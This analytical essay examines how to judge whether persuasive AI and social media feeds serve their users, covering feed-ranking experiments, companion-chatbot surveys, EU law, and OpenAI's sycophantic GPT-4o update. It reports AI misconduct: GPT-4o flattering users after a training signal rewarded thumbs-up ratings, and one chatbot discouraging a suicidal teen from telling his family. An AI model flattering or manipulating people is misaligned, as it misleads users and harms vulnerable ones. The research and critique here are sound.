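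Persuasion can also correct mistakes. For "Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI" (2024), Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand asked 2,190 Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and explain why they believed it. A chatbot then argued against those reasons in a short conversation. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Belief was again self-reported, but a conspiracy theory, unlike a position on a policy question, can be checked against evidence. Correcting a false belief can serve someone's existing goals, as telling Ron which medicine works does, even if the person didn't enjoy the argument.

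The studies used different topics, measures and follow-up periods, so they don't show that true beliefs last longer than the policy opinions in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments. Other experiments cited in the 2026 paper found that AI can also lead people to adopt conspiracy theories, so the size of a change in belief gives a reviewer very little evidence of whether it was good for the person.

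## Field experiments on social media feeds

The chatbot trials gave participants a product that was new to them, whereas most people in social media experiments have used the platform for years. Researchers can't ask these people what they wanted before they started using it, but they can pay them to leave for a while, let them limit their own use, or change how the platform ranks posts. They can then apply several measures of welfare to the same product, and these often give conflicting results.

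### Paying people to leave

Economists often value a free service by its users' willingness to accept, the smallest payment they would take to give it up. *Measuring Social Media Network Effects* (2025) shows how to give people a reason to answer honestly. Respondents see a list of cash offers for deactivating Instagram for a month and say which ones they would take. The researchers randomly select one respondent in a hundred, draw one of the offers at random, and carry out that person's choice for it.

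Suppose a woman would leave Instagram for at least $60. If she claims to need $90 and the random offer is $75, she misses a deal she would have liked. If she claims to need only $40 and the offer is $50, she has to leave for less than Instagram is worth to her. Her answer doesn't affect the size of the offer, so she does best by telling the truth.

*The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) used this kind of question before the 2018 US midterm elections. The median participant required about $100 to deactivate Facebook for four weeks. The researchers then randomly assigned those who would accept less than $102 either to deactivate (580 people) or to a control group (1,081 people).

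People who left Facebook spent more time with family and friends and more time watching television alone. They knew less about the news and were less politically polarised. Their subjective well-being rose by about 0.09 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the 50th percentile to about the 54th. By this measure, Facebook made people slightly worse off, even though it was worth $100 a month by another.

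Perhaps people value things about Facebook that don't improve their mood, such as knowing the news. They may also have expected to miss it more than they did. After the month away, they placed a lower value on Facebook and went on using it less, which led the researchers to conclude that the usual measures may overstate its value. (By their reckoning, an adjusted figure would still be very large.)

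The fall in valuation doesn't show which valuation is right. The later one is better informed if people had wrongly feared losing touch with their friends. But if they had just lost the habit, their tastes had changed, and a month back on Facebook might restore the old ones. The experiment also excluded everyone who asked for more than $102, so it shows little about the people who valued Facebook most.

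A much larger study followed before the 2020 election, with about 35,000 participants according to PetaPixel's *Stanford Paid 35,000 People to Find Out if Quitting Instagram Makes You* (2025). *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State*, by Allcott, Gentzkow and many co-authors, compares people who left for six weeks with people who left for only the first week. The longer break improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Either effect would move an average person up by about two percentiles.

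Some people may have benefited a lot even though the average improvement was small. The improvement seemed to come mainly from people over 35 on Facebook and women under 25 on Instagram. But the researchers call this analysis exploratory, so the pattern is better treated as a hypothesis to test than as grounds for a rule about young women.

Six weeks away may also differ from leaving for good. People who know they are coming back have little reason to find another way of hearing about parties, and their friends may make allowances for them in the meantime. A permanent departure could therefore turn out better or worse than the experiment suggests. (Researchers have since paid people to stop using AI in a similar design, and *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) gives the result in its title.)

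### Limits that people set for themselves

Most people who are unhappy with their use of a platform don't want to leave it. *'I Just Want to Hack Myself to Not Get Distracted'* (2020) notes that Facebook users tend to have narrower goals, such as scrolling less through the newsfeed while still posting in a university group, or staying away during exams but not holidays. A deactivation study can't show whether the platform would be good for them in smaller amounts.

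Allcott, Gentzkow and Song's *Digital Addiction* addresses this question more directly. Besides paying some people to cut down, the researchers gave a random group an app for setting daily time limits on their phones. Changes to a limit took effect the next day, but most people in the group could also press snooze for more time the same day, in some cases after a wait of up to 20 minutes. People with the app still used social media and similar apps about 16% less over 12 weeks.

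Someone who expects to choose well tomorrow gains nothing by restricting tomorrow's choices, so people who set a limit they expect to reach must foresee doing more than they now want to. But they may foresee only part of the excess. Suppose a man wants to spend 60 minutes a day on an app, expects to spend 80 and actually spends 100. He will value a limit for preventing the 20 extra minutes he foresees, not the full 40. *Digital Addiction* found that people were partly unaware of their self-control problems, so demand for limits probably understates those problems.

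People can want to limit their use of a platform and still have a high willingness to accept, which is the payment they would need to give it up. Suppose a woman thinks that her first half-hour a day on Instagram is worth $120 a month to her, and that the second half-hour leaves her $20 a month worse off. She would need to be paid $100 a month to give up Instagram, but she would gain $20 a month from a limit that stopped her after the first half-hour. The $100 is a reason to let her keep Instagram, but it does not justify the autoplay feature that keeps her watching for the second half-hour.

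Arguably, the limits only show what people prefer in advance, so Bernheim and Rangel's dispute over whether to trust such preferences or choices made in the moment applies here too. The 12 weeks reduce this concern somewhat, because a person who regretted being cut off on Monday could raise the limit for Tuesday. Someone who keeps a limit for weeks is still making that judgement away from the feed, but knows what being cut off feels like.

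### A product its users would pay to abolish

A user who quits a platform on her own still has friends on it. In *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024) studied what people would choose if everyone could leave together. In 2023, they asked more than 1,000 American college students about deactivating TikTok or Instagram for four weeks.

Students first stated how much they would need to be paid to deactivate their accounts on their own. The researchers then described a plan in which all participating students at the same university would deactivate if two thirds of the university's students signed up. They asked how much each student would need to be paid to leave if the others were being paid to leave, and then whether each would pay, or need to be paid, for everyone to leave. The table gives the averages for active users.

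| | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving while others stay | Requires $55 | Requires $47 |
| Leaving when the others leave too | Requires $39 | Requires $37 |
| Having everyone leave, including oneself | Would pay $24 | Would pay $6 |

These answers are consistent if being left out is unpleasant. If a world without TikTok is worth zero, using TikTok while everyone else does is worth −$24, because the average student would pay $24 to live in that world instead. Being the only one to leave is $55 worse, or −$79. If the others had left, keeping TikTok would be $39 better than giving it up.

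| | Others use TikTok | Others have left |
|---|---|---|
| Student uses TikTok | −24 | 39 |
| Student leaves | −79 | 0 |

Whatever the others do, this student does better by staying on TikTok. But if everyone stays, they all end up at −24, and if they all left, they would be at zero. The second table simplifies by combining averages over different students and treating the participants as if they were everyone. Not every student is in a trap, since only 60% of TikTok users and 46% of Instagram users would pay for everyone to leave.

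Bursztyn and colleagues express the problem as an equation. A user's individual surplus, which is what willingness to accept normally measures, equals the surplus from the product's existence minus the utility of a non-user:

55 = −24 − (−79)

By the usual method, TikTok's estimated benefit to 1,000 average students over four weeks would be $55,000, but those students would be $24,000 better off without the app.

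Asking users whether they are satisfied would miss this harm, because a student who compares using TikTok with being left out will prefer using it. An ordinary A/B test would miss it too. If a company removed TikTok from a random 1% of students, those students would move from −$24 to −$79, and the company would conclude that the app was worth $55 to each of them. The harm TikTok does by being so widely used affects both groups, so it cancels out of the comparison. To detect it, the company would have to assign whole universities to go without the app.

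The students may have wanted the same things before TikTok existed as they do now. If so, a both-standards test applied to one student at a time would let each of them keep the app. That test uses the wrong baseline, because it compares having the app with a world in which a single user goes without it. The no-system baseline for a social platform has to be a world in which nobody has the platform.

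A company can even profit from making that mistake easier. If it made being left out $10 worse, users would require $65 instead of $55 to leave, although nobody would enjoy the app any more. Bursztyn and colleagues mention the green bubbles that iPhones use for messages from Android phones, which may sell iPhones by making it embarrassing not to have one.

The amounts may be inaccurate for two reasons. Only 57% of those who began the TikTok survey and 46% of those who began the Instagram one agreed to take part in the deactivation study, and those who agreed may have disliked the apps more than the rest did. Students in the Instagram survey also thought the mass deactivation had only about a 45% chance of happening, so some may not have taken the question seriously, but those who thought it more likely gave answers more unfavourable to the platform.

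The researchers also repeated the experiment with navigation apps, to check whether students simply disliked other people being on their phones. On average, students valued the apps less when everyone would lose them than when one person would, but the value was still large and positive. The method therefore doesn't make every product look like a trap, though part of the gap for TikTok may come from something other than fear of missing out.

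Bursztyn and colleagues think traps help explain why people place a high value on platforms that seem to harm them. This is plausible for the harm a platform does by spreading through a whole campus. But it doesn't explain why people who left Facebook individually in 2018 felt better, since leaving a trap while others stay in it should make you feel worse. Habit and mistaken expectations better explain that result.

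### Clicks and stated preferences

A reviewer with no say over whether a platform exists may still have some say over how it ranks posts. Most platforms rank them mainly by predicted engagement. In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) tested whether this ranking gives people the posts they say they want.

In February 2023, researchers collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each of 806 users, along with the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Users saw the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see more like each one. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm. But users in this study rated the algorithm's tweets only slightly higher overall than the most recent ones (by 0.06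 standard deviations), and they rated its political tweets lower (by 0.18).

The algorithm also selected tweets that were angrier and more hostile towards political opponents, and it left readers with a lower opinion of those opponents. A mood-based measure would have been harder to interpret, because readers reported more anger, sadness and anxiety but also more happiness.

Milli and colleagues then ranked the same tweets, about twenty for each user, by the user's stated preferences. The tweets in the resulting feed expressed more happiness and less anger than those in the algorithm's feed. The new feed was also less partisan, but almost entirely because it contained fewer tweets from the other political side. It had fewer attacks on the user's own side and about as many on the other side. A company that ranked posts this way might please its users but expose them to less disagreement.

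The feed had only twenty tweets to choose from, and few of them may have been civil posts from opponents, so a platform with millions of posts might do better. The researchers also tried breaking ties by putting less hostile tweets first, which greatly reduced hostility towards opponents without giving people more tweets from their own side. This is an unusually mild form of paternalism, because it applies an outside standard only where users have said they don't mind either way.

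In an experiment described by Northwestern University (2026), researchers compared an engagement-based feed and a chronological one with a feed that showed fewer posts from extremely active users, fewer toxic posts and more constructive ones. People using this feed saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much. When people enjoy two feeds equally, a reviewer can choose the less toxic one with little loss to anyone.

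Some kinds of engagement seem particularly poor evidence of what people want. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, asked 715 American users of X about their basic values, such as caring for others or respecting tradition, and measured which values the posts in their feeds expressed. Posts from accounts people followed tended to match their values, with an average rank correlation of 0.30. But the values the algorithm promoted correlated at −0.15 with the users' own. The mismatch was larger for Democrats, and in a replication the correlation for Republicans was slightly positive.

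Replies may be part of the reason. People mostly liked and reposted things that fitted their values, but many of their replies may have been arguments. Replies made up only 6.8% of the recorded engagement, but X's algorithm has given a predicted reply up to 27 times the weight of a predicted like. If every other action had the same weight as a like, replies would carry about two thirds of the total weight. Replying to correct a stranger could then lead the algorithm to show the user more posts like the one they corrected. Epstein and colleagues say that this explanation still needs an experimental test.

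Stated preferences are no more independent of ranking algorithms than engagement is, since people state them after years of using ranked feeds. Even the chronological feed that Milli and colleagues used as their baseline contains posts from accounts that people may have followed because of the algorithm.

### Switching the algorithm on and off

An experiment on X shows how much this can matter. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, recruited American users in the summer of 2023, when people could choose between an algorithmic and a chronological feed. They randomly assigned participants to one of the two feeds, regardless of which they had been using, and paid them to use it for about seven weeks; 4,965 people completed the study. The experiment shows the effect of switching the algorithm on for people who had been using the chronological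 feed, and of switching it off for the rest. The table gives the effects in standard deviations.

| Measure | Switching it on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement | +0.14 | −0.06 (no reliable difference) |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12 | +0.02 (no reliable difference) |
| Well-being | −0.03 (no reliable difference) | −0.01 (no reliable difference) |

A company that chose between the feeds based on engagement would switch the algorithm on, while one that chose based on well-being would have no reason to prefer either feed. Neither company would learn from its measure that the algorithm had changed people's political views. For example, 25% of those who switched it on considered the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, compared with 20% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party allegiance and feelings towards the two parties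 didn't detectably change.

Switching the algorithm off did not move people's views in the other direction. The reported P value implies a 95% confidence interval of about −0.03 to +0.06 standard deviations, so the study had enough participants to detect a shift back of 0.12.

The experiment didn't directly test whether the algorithm's effects persist after users return to a chronological feed, although Nature Asia's *X’s algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026) says they do. One group switched the algorithm on and a different group switched it off, but nobody was asked to switch it on and then off again. The people who had already been using the algorithm may have been less open to its influence, in which case there was no effect to reverse. Adjusting for differences in age, education and other characteristics didn't change the result, but the researchers accept that the groups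 may differ in ways they couldn't measure.

The researchers found evidence of one way the influence could last. Among people who switched the algorithm on, 11.7% followed at least one conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Posts from these accounts would keep appearing after a return to the chronological feed. In that feed, posts from conservative accounts would have been 60% more common for people who had used the algorithm than for those who had not. People who switched the algorithm off kept following much the same accounts.

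This also fits the 2018 deactivation study, in which people became less polarised after leaving Facebook. Leaving a platform removes all the posts from the accounts you follow, while changing the ranking removes only some.

The main lesson for a reviewer is that switching an algorithm off does not necessarily undo its effects. Anyone on X could return to the chronological feed with a tap, but that feed was different from the one they would have had if they had never left. A company could make the change easier to undo by saving each user's list of followed accounts before introducing a new algorithm, then offering to restore that list. Even then, people might keep the opinions they had formed in the meantime.

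To test reversibility properly, the company would have to start with people who haven't used the algorithm. It could keep one group on the chronological feed for 14 weeks and give a second group the algorithm for the first seven weeks only. A third group could get the same treatment as the second, but the company would restore their original list of followed accounts when they switched back. If the second group's views stayed different from the first group's and the third group's returned to normal, the followed accounts would explain the persistence.

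Such a trial would have to be large. In a simple comparison of two groups, about 1,100 people in each would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.12 standard deviations. If half of that difference remained, the company would need about 4,400 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

Failing the reversibility test wouldn't show that the algorithm was harmful, since someone who learns from a feed that a medicine is dangerous should still believe it after leaving. Reversibility is more useful for deciding how much evidence to demand before launch, because withdrawing a product is a poor remedy if its effects persist.

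The X experiment also casts doubt on the common practice of testing for harm by taking a feature away from existing users and seeing whether they change. An earlier study of Facebook and Instagram replaced the algorithm with a chronological feed during the 2020 election and found no detectable effect on political attitudes. A harmless algorithm would produce that result, but so would one that had already changed users' attitudes in a lasting way. When they joined the X study in 2023, 76% of participants were already using the algorithmic feed, and some of the others had probably tried it. To learn how a new ranking changes people, a company has to run the experiment before making that ranking the default.

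## Release decisions and surveys of users of deployed chatbots

OpenAI ran an experiment before it made a new version of GPT-4o the default model in ChatGPT in April 2025. The results favoured the new version, but the company began withdrawing it three days after release because it flattered people.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company uses several reward signals to score the model's replies during training. For this update, it added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

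Suppose the main signal scores a candid reply 8 and a flattering one 6, while users' ratings score them 5 and 9 (invented figures). If the ratings have weight w and the main signal 1 − w, the candid reply's combined score is 8 − 3w and the flattering one's is 6 + 3w. With these scores fixed, the flattering reply scores higher overall once w exceeds 1/3.

Before the launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of problems and conversations, generally looked good. The company then ran an A/B test with a small number of users. They preferred the new version's replies and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. But some of the expert testers who try out each new model said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no sycophancy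 test in its release process.

OpenAI says that its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss the problem. Both accounts could be true if the discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI needed a better test in either case, but if employees had already recognised the problem, it also needed a rule for when such a warning should stop a launch.

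The company decided to launch because the users who had tried the update liked it. It completed the rollout on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, so it changed the model's standing instructions that night and began a full rollback on Monday.

OpenAI therefore approved the update by a preference-satisfaction standard, based on the ratings and return visits of people using the new version. The testers' doubts came from a role-based standard, since OpenAI asks them whether a model's replies feel helpful, respectful and in line with its Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave. Users also complained after the launch, so the objections did not come only from the expert testers. A thumbs-up rates one reply to the user's own question, and flattery is easier to spot when the user knows that the idea is bad. For example, when one user asked about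 opening a "soggy cereal cafe", the chatbot replied that the idea "has potential".

The update was in use for only a few days, so it is better evidence that users rate flattering responses highly than that flattery changes what people want.

### What OpenAI changed

OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, said the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. This would help if people tire of flattery, but not if a chatbot gradually teaches its users to want it. In Carroll and colleagues' models, a longer horizon increases the reward for that kind of influence.

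OpenAI made more useful promises in its second account. It said that problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality could now block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process, give more weight to hands-on testing, sometimes let volunteers try a model before release, and announce even subtle updates.

The rollback undid the latest increase in flattery but left an earlier one in place, which shows a problem with comparing each release only with the one before. OpenAI went back to a version from late March, but according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, chief executive Sam Altman had called that version too sycophantic as well. The company kept it because it was better at maths, science and coding.

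### Removing GPT-4o, restoring it and retiring it

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025. OpenAI removed the old model at the same time, and many users protested. The next day, in a post reproduced by Willison (2025), Altman said that Plus subscribers could keep GPT-4o and that OpenAI would "watch usage" to decide for how long. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is editing its GPT-5 rollout on the fly* reports that he also called the sudden removal of older models a mistake.

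OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February, ending a six-month reprieve. Some business customers kept it in their customised chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. Developers could still use versions of it through the API, OpenAI's service for building other software on its models. Digital Matters' *The GPT-4o Shutdown Is January 14* (2026) gives 14 January 2027 as the end date for API access.

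One of OpenAI's reasons was that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. Fortune (2026) put this at about 100,000 people, based on an estimated 100 million daily users. The percentage understates how popular the model was among people who could choose it, because OpenAI had restored it only for paying customers. If 5% of users paid, for example, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with a choice. OpenAI had confirmed in September 2025 that it could switch sensitive or emotional conversations to another model regardless of the user's choice. Some people may have stopped choosing GPT-4o because they couldn't rely on getting it.

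In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied 1,482 English-language posts on X from the first days of the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, 13% described depending on it for work or other tasks, and 6% did both. Claims about users' rights appeared in 28% of posts that mentioned a loss of choice and 15% of those that did not.

Wu collected 61,846 posts in 38 languages, up to March 2026. Of these, 22,879 included a reason, and the table lists the most common ones. A post could include two reasons.

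| Reason for keeping GPT-4o | Share of posts giving a reason |
|---|---|
| Trust, support or a continuing relationship | 37% |
| Style and quality of its replies | 31% |
| Users' rights and fair treatment | 29% |
| No equivalent replacement | 28% |
| Wider public or ethical concerns | 25% |
| Personalised help and shared history | 11% |

Wu used GPT-4o mini, a smaller relative of the model in dispute, to sort the posts, so the exact percentages deserve some caution. The posts came from only 6,270 accounts, all of which had used the hashtag #keep4o, so they show why people wanted the model back but not how many of its former users did.

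### Whether the protests should count

The simplest reason to honour these preferences is that the model may have helped the people who hold them. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a user who said the model had helped them through anxiety, depression and some of the darkest periods of their life. Other users had built their work around it. A preference also isn't defective just because a product created it, as when someone comes to love jazz by going to a concert.

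Even if OpenAI should never have made GPT-4o so affectionate, removing it left users with the preferences they had formed by using it, so they felt its loss. A company that helped create an attachment arguably owes more care to the people who formed it.

Users' attachment to GPT-4o can also be a reason to discount their protests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026* reports that one critic, Terre, saw the movement itself as evidence of the problem, because he thought GPT-4o had become so good at catering to people's preferences that it led them to resist its retirement. If a company had to keep any product that its users would miss badly enough, the products that created the most dependence would be the hardest to withdraw.

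In August 2025, Altman raised a related worry, quoted in Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy*, about people who think they feel better after talking to ChatGPT but are "unknowingly nudged away from their longer term well-being (however they define it)". The words in brackets seem to let users set the standard, but someone who has been nudged for a year may define well-being differently by the end. TechRadar's *Sam Altman is ‘uneasy’ about the way people use ChatGPT* reports that he also said treating adults like adults would sometimes include pushing back so that they get what they "really want". This informed-preference standard requires somebody to work out what a user really wants.

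Terre's argument is a good reason not to treat the protests as proof that GPT-4o was good for its users, since people might protest just as loudly about losing something that had made them dependent. But it doesn't show that the model was bad for them. It also doesn't address users' complaints about lost work or unfair treatment, and a company could use it to dismiss almost any complaint about a popular product.

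Users' attachment should probably count for little when a company decides whether to release another model like GPT-4o. It should count for much more when the company decides how to withdraw one, because users' distress is real whatever caused it. Users got two weeks' notice of withdrawal in 2026, an improvement on none in 2025. Lai suggests that companies also offer archives, optional access to old models, or ways to carry parts of a relationship over to a new one.

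It would also help to know how former users felt several months later. 量子位's *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, describes supporters who were still campaigning for GPT-4o in October 2026, eight months after OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT. One proposed that OpenAI publish the model's weights so that others could run it independently. The campaign shows that some users still wanted the model, though some of them had kept using it through the API. It doesn't show how common this was among former users, because people who had stopped missing the model had no reason to post.

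### Aims, thresholds and outside checks

OpenAI calls its aim "healthy engagement". A spokesperson told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the company tracks return visits as a sign that people find ChatGPT useful. This treats a return visit as a revealed preference, which is reasonable for someone who needs help with a spreadsheet but less so for someone who can't stop using the chatbot.

User feedback on style still influences releases. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* say that GPT-5.3 Instant, a 2026 model, directly reflects feedback on tone, relevance and conversational flow, and that problems in these areas don't always show up in benchmarks. The company relied on similar evidence in April 2025, so it matters a lot whether results from its newer tests can override user feedback.

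OpenAI said in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) that it would add emotional reliance to its baseline safety tests for future models. It reported that an updated GPT-5 behaved as intended in 97% of difficult test conversations about reliance, compared with 50% for the previous version. OpenAI wrote the test, defined the intended behaviour and scored the answers automatically.

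In its accounts of the April release, OpenAI said that bad behaviour can block a launch, but gave no threshold for how sycophantic a model would have to be. The clearest numerical target in Hill and Valentino-DeVries's report is for usage. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo whose goals included increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year.

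OpenAI has estimated that 0.15% of users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, which would be about 1.2 million of its 800 million weekly users. The estimate could help the company notice a change between versions, but it doesn't show how many of these people are worse off.

Outsiders have checked some of the results. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the non-profit Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford compared GPT-5 with GPT-4o in October 2025. GPT-5 was better at detecting mental health problems but missed harmful patterns that developed over a long conversation. An MIT lab that had earlier worked with OpenAI also found a significant improvement in simulated crises, but GPT-5 still faltered when users described feeling addicted to chatbots. These checks assessed the chatbot's conduct and didn't measure how its users were doing months later.

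### Differences between companion users

Researchers have surveyed many people who use chatbots for company, but the results don't support a single verdict. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence on psychological and social effects mixed. *Disrupted Companionship* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that the effects depend on users' circumstances and how they use the chatbot.

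In *Self-Expansion Through AI*, Sahandi and Banks (2026) studied 467 adults in Britain and the United States who talked to AI for social purposes. They grouped people by how useful they found the AI, how close they felt to it, whether they thought it could feel, and two measures of companionship. The five groups that emerged ranged from people who treated the AI as a tool to people who had an intimate bond with it. Members of groups with closer bonds felt more cared for and connected, but loneliness differed only slightly between groups.

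The first result is partly circular, because people who say they feel close to a chatbot will naturally also say that the relationship gives them closeness. The loneliness result is more informative because it suggests that someone can have a satisfying relationship with a chatbot and still be about as lonely as someone who uses one as a tool.

An earlier study by Liu and colleagues divided users of companion chatbots into seven groups. One group, which *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes as "satisfied dependents", reported both less loneliness and more problematic use. A reviewer who measured only one of these outcomes would consider the group a success or a failure depending on which one they measured.

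An average can hide such differences. Suppose that 30 out of 100 users become two points less lonely, 20 become three points lonelier and the other 50 don't change. The average change is zero, the same as for a chatbot that affected nobody. Adding an average for dependence doesn't solve the problem, because two averages can't show whether the same users became both dependent and less lonely. If so, each of them may find the exchange worthwhile, but otherwise some users become dependent while others become less lonely.

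Rare benefits are also easy to miss. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 3% of users of Replika, a companion app, said it had helped prevent them from killing themselves. Even if only some of them are right, this enormous benefit would barely affect the average score on a well-being questionnaire.

The harms that users reported in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) also varied, and included anger, sadness, loneliness and a loss of autonomy. Some people who saw the chatbot as a real companion were distressed because they felt it gave them too little attention or care. A warmer chatbot might relieve their distress in the short run but deepen the reliance that made them vulnerable.

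### Cause, and the people who stopped

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people having mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them were hospitalized and three died. These cases can't be used to estimate how often ChatGPT causes a crisis, because some of its hundreds of millions of users will have one while using it whether or not it contributed, and reporters won't hear about every case.

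One chatbot discouraged a suicidal teenager from telling his family about his intentions. A reviewer can reject that behaviour under a role-based standard without first proving that it caused his death. Reviewers should be equally cautious about cause in favourable reports, because Replika users who credit the app with saving them can't know what they would have done without it.

Surveys can also leave cause and effect unclear. The full title of *Living with AI Companions* (2026) states that sustained AI companionship "predicts" lower well-being through less human interaction. But these users, like the heaviest users in Fang and colleagues' trial, may have lost friends first and then turned to the chatbot more.

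Most surveys also leave out people who have stopped using the product. Sahandi and Banks analysed active users. *How AI Companionship Develops* (Hwang, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 303 current users and followed 110 of them for four weeks. *Intimate Strangers by Design* (2026) recruited from Reddit communities about AI companionship and acknowledges that this probably over-represents people already invested in it.

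Suppose that 1,000 people try a companion chatbot, which helps 400 of them and harms 600. If 300 of those it helped and 60 of those it harmed are still using it a year later, a survey of current users will show that it helped 83%. But people who get better may leave because they no longer need it, while those who have become dependent stay. If 100 of those it helped and 300 of those it harmed remain, the survey will show that it helped 25%. The true figure is 40% in both cases, and the survey alone would not show whether its figure was too high or too low.

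People whose companion chatbot has shut down didn't choose to leave, so interviewing them can't replace interviewing users who quit. To reach those users, a company would have to enrol people in the survey when they sign up and keep contacting all of them, including those who cancel in the second week.

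## Legal tests for persuasive and personalising systems

OpenAI decided for itself what evidence it needed before it changed ChatGPT. Legislators and courts have begun to make some of these decisions for companies. Their rules differ on who has to prove what about a product, what the product is compared with, and whether a company can defend itself by pointing to satisfied users.

### Manipulation under the EU's AI Act

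Article 5 of the AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, prohibits some practices. Radel-Cormann, of the European Audiovisual Observatory, notes that the prohibitions have applied since 2 February 2025. A breach can cost a company up to €35 million or 7% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

Point (a) of the article covers manipulation. An authority has to establish four elements:

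1. The AI system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting someone's behaviour.
3. It does this by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision, so that they take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. This causes significant harm to that person or to others, or is reasonably likely to.

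Despite the word "purposefully", the prohibition applies even to a company that never meant to manipulate anyone, as the Future of Privacy Forum explains in *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*. The European Commission's non-binding *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) recognise that a system may learn to manipulate from its training data, or because manipulation gets better ratings from people during training. A chatbot trained on thumbs-up ratings could therefore use a prohibited technique that nobody planned.

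Warning users isn't always a defence either, because the Act's preamble also mentions techniques that people know about and still can't resist. Some philosophical definitions of manipulation, by contrast, cover only hidden influence.

The baseline is what the person would have decided without the technique, which is narrower than the no-system baseline. An ordinary A/B test can provide good evidence of this. If a company removes a technique for a random half of its users and more of that half cancel than of the other half, the technique was keeping some of the other half subscribed.

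The part about informed decisions is harder to apply to a product that changes what people want. Suppose a companion chatbot makes someone fonder of it over a year without telling them anything false. When they renew their subscription, they may know every relevant fact and still want the companion. They wouldn't have renewed without its influence, but it is hard to call their decision uninformed. A court might still do so, because the preamble also refers to impaired autonomy and free choice.

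Under the guidelines, whether harm is significant depends on its severity, duration and reversibility, whether it builds up over time, and how vulnerable the affected people are. One of their examples is a therapeutic chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking. The Commission doesn't regard the discomfort of giving up as significant harm, so the chatbot isn't prohibited. Christman and Ammann, who judge a preference by how it came about, might well object to the hidden influence. Article 5 combines a test of the means with an outside standard of harm, and a company breaches it only if it fails both.

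The Commission distinguishes manipulation from lawful persuasion by how the influence works. Lawful persuasion may appeal to people's emotions, but it is open about its aims, gives accurate information and leaves people able to weigh it up. Personalised recommendations can count as lawful persuasion if the company explains how they work and gives users control over them. Under the preamble, ordinary commercial practices, such as advertising that complies with other laws, are not in themselves harmful manipulation. A chatbot that openly argues for one side could still fall short on accuracy, as Hackenburg and colleagues' more persuasive models did.

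Point (b) of Article 5 prohibits systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation. The authority has to show distorted behaviour and significant harm, as in point (a), but not a manipulative technique or an impaired decision. The guidelines don't count loneliness as a social or economic situation, because it can happen to anybody. If they did, point (b) would cover the person who knowingly renews. Instead, they leave the exploitation of lonely people to point (a), where the authority has to prove all four elements.

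User satisfaction isn't a defence under either point, since people can be satisfied with a decision that harms them. It may still protect a company in practice, because satisfied people seldom complain and the authority needs evidence of harm.

### Risk assessments and the TikTok case

The Digital Services Act (DSA), the EU's law on online platforms, requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the risks their design poses, including serious effects on people's physical and mental well-being. They must do this at least once a year and before introducing a feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks. They must then take reasonable, proportionate and effective measures to reduce the risks. Authorities don't have to prove significant harm under the DSA.

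These platforms must also offer at least one version of each recommender system that isn't based on profiling. This preserves an opportunity in Sugden's sense, but the X experiment suggests that switching to that version may not undo the effects of having used the personalised one.

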